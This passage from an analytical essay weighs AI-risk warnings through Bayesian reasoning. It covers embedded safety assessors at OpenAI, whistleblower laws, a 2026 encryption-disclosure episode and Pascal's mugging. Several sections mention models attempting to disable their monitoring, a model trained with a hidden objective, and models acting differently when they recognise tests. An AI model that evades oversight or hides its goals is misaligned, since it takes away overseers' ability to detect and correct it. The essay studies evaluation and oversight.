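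Gyges is right that the comparison with bank examiners is weak here, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But METR can be useful without the power to give orders. If Anthropic ended the arrangement soon after a critical report, outsiders would have good reason to take the criticism more seriously.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, describes a programme that gives less access than that to its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

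Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the nonprofit will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation by its models. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing, must approve the staff who take part, and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to cut non-public information from its report. Transluce may then say whether the cuts affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

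Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Its public report will therefore omit these results whether they are alarming or comforting. The omission has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that the internal models are safe.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to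 confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics say the assessors will miss too much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

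Goodfire's verdict will be the hardest to treat as independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Its research resembles a contractor's work, though these ties don't make the research worse.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, provided it has a fixed limit, like the 135 days Anthropic allowed itself for the software flaws it kept secret in April.

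Even with these restrictions, the assessors can see things that a finished product would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. If Apollo finds one clear attempt by a model to disable its monitoring, that confirms that part of a warning. A reassurance is harder to confirm. OpenAI wants Apollo to assess the claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but the most Apollo could report in support is that it found no attempts in the records it searched.

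### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so AI companies don't pay for its work. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it tests unreleased systems by agreement. The government also wants investment from AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay friendly with them.

The institute's published test results are the easiest of these verdicts for an outsider to use, because they include success rates and test conditions. As with Claude Mythos Preview, they can confirm what a model can do, but they can't confirm that releasing it would cause a disaster or that a model that fails the tests is harmless.

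Any reviewer's test results also mean less when models recognise the tests, because the models may then behave differently than they do in ordinary use.

### How much a reviewer's verdict should count

Suppose an employee claims that a company's model disabled its own monitoring, and an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance this is true. A reviewer then examines the evidence. How much weight the reviewer's verdict deserves depends on how often the reviewer confirms true claims (the hit rate) and how often the reviewer confirms false ones (the false-alarm rate).

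ratio for a confirmation = hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate

ratio for a failure to confirm = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer confirms 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a confirmation is eight times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If 20 out of 100 claims are true, the reviewer would confirm 16 of them and 8 of the 80 false ones. So 16 of the 24 confirmed claims, or 67%, would be true.

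| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance the claim is true if confirmed | Chance if not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with full access | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Careful, but the company selects the records | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| Inclined to trust the company | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Inclined to believe warnings | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

A reviewer's verdict is most informative when it goes against the reviewer's bias. If METR's social ties make it lenient, its criticisms of Anthropic deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk is low. But many people who test AI for dangers took up the work because they already feared AI, and that bias would make their agreement that the risk is low more informative than their criticism. An outsider who doesn't know which bias is stronger shouldn't adjust much for either.

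Nobody has measured these rates for the reviewers of 2026, but one experiment suggests that access matters. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable hit rate, and no team received a normal model, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm. Companies could measure both rates by giving reviewers a mix of normal and altered models without telling them which is which.

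A second reviewer with the same rates as the first one in the table would raise the 67% to 94%, but only if they confirmed the claim independently.

Outsiders also need to know which reviews have begun. Suppose a company publishes every review that clears it but blocks half of those that don't. Anyone who knows a review took place can treat a missing report as a bad sign, but everyone else will see a misleadingly good record. OpenAI and its assessors deserve credit for announcing their work before anyone knew the results.

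### Iraq's weapons and the reviewers who agreed

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, officials in several countries had clearance to read the secret evidence about its weapons, and most reached the same wrong conclusion. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The British government had published similar claims the month before. After the invasion, search teams found some old, abandoned chemical munitions but no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

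Part of the agreement came from shared sources. The commission found that the American claim about mobile biological weapons factories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on about a hundred reports, but did not let the Americans interview him properly. He later admitted he had made the story up. The commission also criticised the president's daily briefings for repeating the same few sources so often that there seemed to be many.

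The judgements lost caveats when they were published. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version of the October estimate had dropped phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. In Britain that year, Lord Butler's review found the government's dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. The dossier claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain that this was thought to mean battlefield weapons.

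Few people challenged the shared assumption that Iraq was hiding something, which the Senate committee blamed on groupthink. But centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium. They knew more about centrifuges than the analysts who overruled them, and they were right. United Nations inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. Butler was surprised that neither the British government nor its intelligence agencies had reconsidered the evidence as these results came in. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry similarly concluded in 2016 that the intelligence was flawed and that people should have challenged it.

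The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought that even with better procedures, careful analysts would probably still have wrongly concluded that Iraq had such weapons, but with much less confidence. The inquiries took place because the reviewers had failed, so their findings don't show how often cleared reviewers are wrong.

The same mistakes could easily occur with AI. METR, Apollo and Transluce will all use records that OpenAI supplies, so a verdict they all share may be worth little more than a verdict from one of them. They could guard against this by stating which evidence each collected independently. Companies could also admit at least one reviewer who doubts the usual arguments about AI catastrophe and one who fears it more than the company does, and let both publish a dissent. A shared assumption that a company's safeguards work would support a false reassurance,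 just as the reviewers' shared assumption in Iraq supported an alarm.

### Employees who report to a regulator

Reviewers can miss evidence because they don't know it exists. Employees may know where to look, but they can't safely take a secret to OpenAI's assessors. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. An employee who fears losing their job would do better to go to a public authority.

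California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees from retaliation, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified, and the act would not have protected his posts on X in any case.

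The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees can report a breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents from a company and test its models. The law also protects people who go public, but usually only if they reported the breach first and nobody acted, or if the danger is imminent. Its main weakness is that a company can build something dangerous without breaking any rule. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not the company has broken the law. But Britain has no dedicated AI regulator with the power to inspect what they report.

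A regulator's power to investigate is the main reason to take a confidential report more seriously than a public post. Suppose an employee says that managers ignored a memo about a model that had evaded its monitoring. On X, the employee can't attach the memo without breaking a confidentiality agreement, so readers can judge only how honest the employee seems. A regulator can obtain the memo, check its date, question each manager separately, and go back to the employee with the company's answer. If the employee made the story up, the regulator will probably find out.

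A report to a regulator does not help outsiders until the regulator tells them something, though a speaker who says they have filed one has at least made a claim that an authority can check. Most people who warn about AI have not done that. Regulators could publish how many reports they receive, how many they investigate and how many turn out to be justified, without revealing their contents. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised summaries of these reports in 2027.

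## A worked case: the encryption warnings of November and December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had secretly broken the encryption that protects the internet. Within two weeks Anthropic had published one discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed that they were withholding others. Outsiders had to judge the danger without seeing most of the evidence, and many of them mixed up three claims:

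- RSA is broken. RSA is a method from 1977 that protects much web traffic and banking. It relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. "Broken" here means that someone can recover ordinary 2,048-bit keys in practice.
- Post-quantum standards are weakened. The US standards body NIST has approved newer methods, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that are meant to resist quantum computers. "Weakened" here means that someone has found a better attack on the mathematics behind them, even if nobody could carry it out.
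- AI companies hold undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography, meaning the older methods that the new standards will replace.

An AI company that had secretly broken RSA would know of an undisclosed weakness. An outsider who suspects AI companies of breaking RSA should therefore think it at least as likely that they know of some undisclosed weakness as that they have broken RSA.

The table shows how one imaginary outsider's probabilities change during the episode. Each cell gives a likelihood ratio, then the resulting probability in brackets. All the numbers are illustrative, including the starting probabilities, and other reasonable people would choose different ones.

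| Event | RSA is broken | Post-quantum standards are weakened | Companies hold undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1%) | (5%) | (10%) |
| 25 November: Scott Aaronson writes of "bombshells" | 2 (2%) | 2 (10%) | 3 (25%) |
| 27 November: Aaronson separates knowledge from rumour | 0.7 (1.4%) | 1.5 (14%) | 0.7 (19%) |
| 27–30 November: the RSA rumour and the German review | 1.1 (1.5%) | 1 (14%) | 1 (19%) |
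| 29 November: 21 cryptographers form a review group | 1 (1.5%) | 2 (24%) | 1.2 (22%) |
| 30 November: Anthropic's papers and the group's verdict | 0.5 (0.8%) | 1,000 (over 99%) | 0.7 (16%) |
| 2 December: the US government's statements | 2 (1.5%) | 1 (over 99%) | 10 (66%) |
| 3 December: British confirmation | 1 (1.5%) | 1 (over 99%) | 3 (85%) |
| 5 December: the companies' joint statement | 0.5 (0.8%) | 1 (over 99%) | 10 (98%) |

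### What Scott Aaronson asserted

Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who writes a widely read blog. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page that tracked the evidence, quotes his post of 25 November. He wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were withholding one or more major discoveries in cryptography, but much less confident about what they were. He also wrote that some new algorithms would break systems already in use.

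He could reliably report what people had told him, but he had not seen the work, and his remark about breaking systems was a forecast. His "multiple" sources may also have all been describing one briefing, because Anthropic had shown unpublished results to several cryptographers on 16 November. An outsider could justifiably believe that the companies had found something, and should have considered all three claims slightly more likely.

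Two days later, in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he had specific information that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming, and that it would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of dangerous breaks, but had no specific information about them. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the companies' mathematical breakthroughs had proved correct, and because it would be "astonishing" luck if every current method survived AI mathematicians.

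The theoretical result now explained part of his earlier certainty, so outsiders should have brought their probabilities for the RSA and undisclosed-weakness claims back down somewhat. His point about luck was a reason to start with a high probability, and an outsider who had already allowed for AI's progress shouldn't have counted it again.

### The RSA rumour and the German review

The rumour then grew without gaining any evidence. According to *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), someone posted on Friday 27 November that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, The Guardian reported "bombshell" revelations on Saturday, and Elon Musk endorsed the rumour on Sunday. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Musk had heard it "from a few people". None of these repetitions came with a named source who had seen an attack on RSA, and all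 of them could have started from the same few posts.

On Monday morning Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim. Tangermann's headline presented this as a warning that RSA may have been cracked. But a computer security agency would review such a claim whether or not it was true, so the review had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Outsiders could believe that officials were taking the rumour seriously, but they had almost no more reason than on Friday to believe the rumour itself.

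### The review group and Anthropic's four papers

On 29 November, 21 experts from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on the disclosure of encryption breaks. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared a link to a statement the group had not yet published and said the group was independent of Anthropic.

A pending statement suggested that the group had something real to assess, and was consistent with the theoretical result Aaronson expected. There was also some reason to guess that the result concerned post-quantum methods. HAWK, the proposed signature scheme that Anthropic's model attacked in July, was built on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), as Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA also depend on lattice problems that seem hard to solve.

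More information leaked on Monday. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote that he had a copy of Anthropic's result and that it was "very significant" but did not concern RSA. Charles Hoskinson, who had also been briefed, had published a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he knew it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reports that someone recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. The guessing could not have worked if Hoskinson had added a long random number to the title before hashing it.

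Anthropic published four papers that day. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack problems about "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns allow smaller keys but give an attacker more to exploit. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three support the security of lattice methods. Anthropic also released computer-checked versions of the proofs.

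The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day. The group called the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The attack also needed far more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical.

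An attack can be better in theory and worse in practice because theorists compare how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack on blocks of size n needs 2ⁿ steps and a new one needs 2 to the power of 50 × (log₂ n)². If n is 65,536, the new attack needs 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ steps and the old one 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. If n is 256, the new attack needs 2³²⁰⁰ steps and the old one only 2²⁵⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the size of each structured block at 256, and their stronger versions use more blocks instead of bigger ones, so they never reach the block sizes at which this new attack would need fewer steps.

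Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the group expected researchers to improve the attack. But breaking ML-KEM would have taken no less computation on 30 November than the day before. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new post-quantum standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older methods.

For two weeks, outsiders had to rely on trusted reviewers whom Anthropic had chosen to brief. Once the papers were published, any cryptographer could read them and object. Keegan Ryan, who had forged a certificate for Google's proof that spring, also found in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography.

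The papers also explained most of the rumours, so an outsider should have become less inclined to believe that RSA was broken or that the companies were hiding weaknesses in current methods. The companies were in fact hiding weaknesses, so for two days an outsider who reasoned well was further from the truth on that point. Recht went further and treated the papers as a full explanation, calling them "a total nothing result". Aaronson wrote that he still couldn't dismiss the other rumours, though he had no specific information to support them.

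### The US government's two statements

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA (2026) wrote in its notice that AI companies had told the government of new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US agencies also issued a statement that day saying the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

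Both messages could be true, although many people found them contradictory. An attack that cut the time needed to break a system from a billion years to a million would affect its security without endangering anyone. The reassurance also denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one later.

There were two innocent explanations for the notice. First, it might have referred only to Anthropic's lattice papers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency had not ruled this out. But the NSA wrote of several companies, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Second, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that the agency already had a 1 January deadline for its own move to post-quantum methods.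 That could explain why the notice came in December, but not why it mentioned AI companies. A ratio of 10 in favour of undisclosed weaknesses seems reasonable, and an outsider could now believe that they probably existed.

The evidence about RSA was mixed. If the companies had found weaknesses in current methods, RSA might be one of the methods affected. But the guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, which would be odd advice if RSA had been broken. The illustrative ratio of 2 reflects both points.

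Outsiders also tried to work out which methods the companies had weakened. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might remain usable for a while. He also inferred that the attack needed no quantum computer, because no news of better quantum computers accompanied it. His reading was careful, but the NSA had told operators to remove methods it does not currently approve for these systems, and it would probably have done so even if those methods were sound. His inference about elliptic curves therefore deserves a modest ratio, perhaps 2 or 3.

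Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had more than public documents to go on. He said he had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His mention of RSA could be a hint that it was affected or simply cautious advice to replace all the older methods, so his list is weaker evidence than his confirmation that there was something to brief him about.

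On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This ruled out one of the innocent explanations. But Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse's statement adds a good deal of evidence if British mathematicians checked the discovery themselves, but much less if Britain only passed on the American assessment. The table uses a ratio of 3 because outsiders didn't know which had happened.

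KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) reports that the centre also kept 1 January 2031 as its target for the most urgent changes. It would hardly have kept that date if it had expected criminals to read bank traffic within months.

### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The first point ruled out faulty software as the cause. That possibility was important because badly generated RSA keys have exposed real devices before, without any advance in factoring.

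The companies had some reason to boast, since finding such weaknesses makes their models look powerful. But they made a specific claim about reports to a government that could have contradicted them, and the White House repeated their statement. After 5 December an outsider could be almost certain that undisclosed weaknesses existed, but not that they were serious.

The companies' assurance that there was no "immediate threat to the public" deserves less weight than their admission. They had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and both the companies and the government had reason to calm people after a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official saying that nobody needed to hoard food. The wording also allowed for a company that had a working attack but could say it posed no immediate threat because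 nobody else had it. In the illustration, the assurance lowers the probability that RSA is broken by only about half.

### Whether the separate discoveries are independent evidence

By 5 December three US agencies, a British one, Prince, Anthropic and OpenAI had all confirmed that there was a discovery. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had also called for faster migration. All these statements rest on what Anthropic and OpenAI found, so an outsider should count at most two original sources, plus whatever checking the governments did.

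Two independent sources would still be valuable. Suppose a company that reports a new weakness is mistaken one time in ten. If two companies found the same weakness without contact, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a hundred. But the companies did not say they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither discovery confirms the other in this way.

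Discovering something "separately" also doesn't rule out influence. As Craig Gidney warned about Google's hidden circuit, news that a solution exists makes it easier to find. To judge whether that happened here, an outsider would need to know when each company started looking and what it had heard, but the companies are withholding their "exact discovery timelines". They may have good security reasons, but without those timelines outsiders can't treat the two discoveries as fully independent.

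If the discoveries were independent, the weaknesses are probably not very hard for advanced AI to find. Other countries' laboratories may then find them too, which makes migration more urgent and secrecy less useful.

### Whether earlier migration is a costly signal

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out". Fortune treated this as central to the news in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Like other spending on defences, the move could be a costly signal.

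The companies' plan to upgrade their encryption is a weak signal of sincerity so far. On 5 December it was still only a promise. They would have had to upgrade eventually, so a bluffer would lose only the extra cost of hurrying. If the work costs $100 million whenever it is done and rushing adds $30 million, that loss is $30 million at most. A bluffer would also gain protection against future quantum computers and might please government customers.

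Outsiders will be able to check part of it in 2027, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which method it uses to agree on keys. They will not be able to see most internal systems. The choice of mid-2027 suggests that the companies, which know more about the discoveries than almost anyone, sincerely consider the danger real but not imminent. They would have little reason to abandon a plan lasting several years if they thought their discoveries were harmless, and they could not wait that long if they expected an attack within weeks.

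### The tracker that moved only on evidence

America 2.0 opened its tracker on 28 November, and on 29 November it gave a rating of "low" to the evidence that RSA had been broken. The next rating, "mixed", required a published method or a statement from an AI company. "Credible" required a method that outside cryptographers had checked, or a repeatable demonstration on a substantial key. "Confirmed" required real-size keys broken in a way that others could repeat. The editors also listed in advance what would change their assessment, including an official revision of RSA guidance because of a new attack, and said that rumours and "bombshell" language would not.

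This rule worked well against repetition. The rating did not rise when The Guardian ran its story, and a reader who relied on it would have avoided the weekend's panic about RSA. The tracker also kept the RSA claim separate from news about other mathematics, and was more careful than many headlines in describing what Aaronson had written.

But a rule that waits for checkable evidence can't detect a well-kept secret. Suppose an AI company had broken RSA and told only the NSA, and that there was a 10% chance of checkable evidence emerging by 29 November. The tracker would still have had a 90% chance of showing "low" that day. If RSA was safe, the tracker was almost certain to show "low". The rating was therefore about 0.9 times as likely if RSA had been secretly broken as if it was safe, so seeing it barely lowers the probability of a secret break. "Low" described only the public evidence,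 and it would be a mistake to read it as the probability of a secret break.

The tracker's question was also too narrow for the warning that proved true. A weakness in elliptic curves could have been an emergency for much of the internet while the tracker still correctly rated the evidence about RSA "low". A second rating, for the claim that companies held undisclosed weaknesses in any current method, would have helped. Official statements would have had to count as evidence for that claim, since nobody was likely to publish anything better.

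### The case against secrecy

Critics made their strongest case about the lattice papers. Recht argued that Anthropic had no need to withhold them, because nobody could use the attack, and that by doing so it let rumours cause a panic. Anthropic could reply that it did not know on 16 November whether cryptographers would quickly find a version that needed less computation. The delay also meant that the public got the review group's verdict on the same day as the papers. Aaronson's complaint is harder to answer. He did not understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours had started, since there was no imminent threat.

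Others accept some delay. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any real system. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University quoted by Tangermann, thinks a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, withhold the details and give the world time to move to safer methods.

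Anthropic and OpenAI came close to Yu's standard in December, but they did not name the affected methods or set a date for publishing. Naming the methods might show attackers where to look, but without the names, an organisation that can replace only one system this year can't tell which is most exposed. A deadline would have revealed nothing useful to attackers, and it would have shown outsiders when to become suspicious of further silence.

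In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had an interest in citing her because they want to continue their own research, but her argument is still sound. It also implies that secrecy can help only for a limited time. If adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, defenders need to know soon which methods to replace.

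### What remained unconfirmed on 6 December

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported on 6 December that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected methods. They also had not said whether the discoveries broke those methods or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Whitehouse had declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. No outsider had confirmed how many weaknesses there were or how much any attack would cost to run.

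Several steps could settle these questions without anyone publishing an attack. NIST could set a challenge with a fresh key and see whether the companies recover the secret, or the companies could offer a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its circuit. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could inspect the findings and report what they affect and how badly. If NIST withdrew a method because of a new attack, that would confirm which one was at risk. The companies could also publish a hash of their findings now, so that outsiders could later check that the findings had not changed.

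None of these would work for a forecast of human extinction. The encryption weaknesses already exist, a few dozen mathematicians could check them in private, and the truth will probably come out within a few years. The imaginary outsider could go from 10% to 98% in eleven days because two governments had seen the discovery or heard about it from an ally, and were willing to say it was real. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% concerns systems that nobody has built, so he has no finding of this kind that a government could confirm.

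## Deciding what to do while doubt remains

Legislators will have to vote on AI bills before anyone can confirm or refute Evan Hubinger's forecast. They can think a warning is probably false and still have good reason to act on it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. They need to know how probable the danger must be before a particular measure is worth its cost.

### The threshold for acting

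The calculation that gave a break-even probability of 0.2% for a $1 billion safety measure works for any measure. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do damage L, and a measure costs C and would avert a share e of the loss. The public pays C whether or not the danger is real, so the measure is worth buying only when its expected saving is larger:

p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

If a measure costs $10 billion and would avert half of a $10 trillion loss, it would save $5 trillion (e × L), so the threshold is again 0.2%. A legislator who puts the danger at 1% would be right to vote for the measure, even while 99% sure that the money will achieve nothing.

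The threshold depends as much on the measure as on the danger. If the same $10 billion averted only 5% of the loss, the threshold would be 2%, and if it averted 0.5%, the threshold would be 20%. Doubt about whether a measure will work also raises the threshold, since a measure with a one in ten chance of averting half the loss averts 5% on average. Public argument is mostly about how likely the catastrophe is (p), but a committee can often learn more by asking how much of the loss a measure would avert (e).

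Measures can also create risks. A rule that slows careful companies might let a careless one build the dangerous system first. If the measure has a probability r of causing some other loss H, legislators should add r × H to its cost:

p > (C + r × H) ÷ (e × L)

A 0.1% chance of causing a separate $10 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected cost, which doubles the threshold to 0.4%. A 1% chance raises the threshold to 2.2%.

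The formula compares acting now with never acting, but legislators can also wait. Suppose the danger is 1%, spread evenly over ten years. A year's delay gives up about 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion of protection. It saves $10 billion if the year's evidence shows the measure is unnecessary, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting such evidence is better than even. The sceptics and worried experts who looked in 2023 for evidence that would change their minds expected little from any single finding before 2030, so an even chance within one year looks optimistic.

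### Pascal's mugging

This arithmetic is harder to rely on when the possible loss is extinction. If each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators use, L is $80 quadrillion. The threshold for the same measure then falls to one in four million, so a speaker could demand $10 billion with almost no evidence.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, so he hands over the wallet in exchange for an expected hundred days.

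Balfour adapts the story to extinction in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a plague will wipe out humanity unless Pascal buys him a pint, because the brewery also makes the vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the stranger is right. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves an expected ten lives.

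An appeal to prevent a catastrophe can be a Pascal's mugging even when the catastrophe is quite likely, though people who fear AI sometimes argue otherwise. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The case for helping depends on the chance that the help makes a difference, which is p × e in the formula, so a p(doom) of 50% gives nobody a reason to support a useless remedy.

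Most probabilities in the AI debate, however, are nothing like the mugger's. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), give the example of wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles. They also suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Even counting only people alive today, that would save an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, which is very cheap for a safety measure. But the 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess, and the low cost per life depends on it.

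One defence against muggings is to demand evidence that separates a warning from its rivals. *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises people who assign a "nontrivial" probability to an enormous claim and then rely on the stakes to justify acting on it. The same reasoning would support an invented threat, such as a dictator named Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that Pascal may ignore a tiny chance of reward for handing over his wallet if an equal chance cancels it, such as the chance that someone else in the alley will reward him for keeping it. The paper adds that a being with the powers the mugger claims would hardly need a wallet, so the request is evidence against his story, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

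Balfour's mugger replies that rival stories are rarely exactly equally probable, and that when the stakes are huge, the smallest difference decides the matter. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think the difference favours the mugger. That seems right about the mugger, but experiments in which AI models evade controls give at least some reason to think AI catastrophe is more likely than an invented opposite. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting on the post, also objects that people disagree about what is implausible, so sceptics can't treat their own starting probability as the default.

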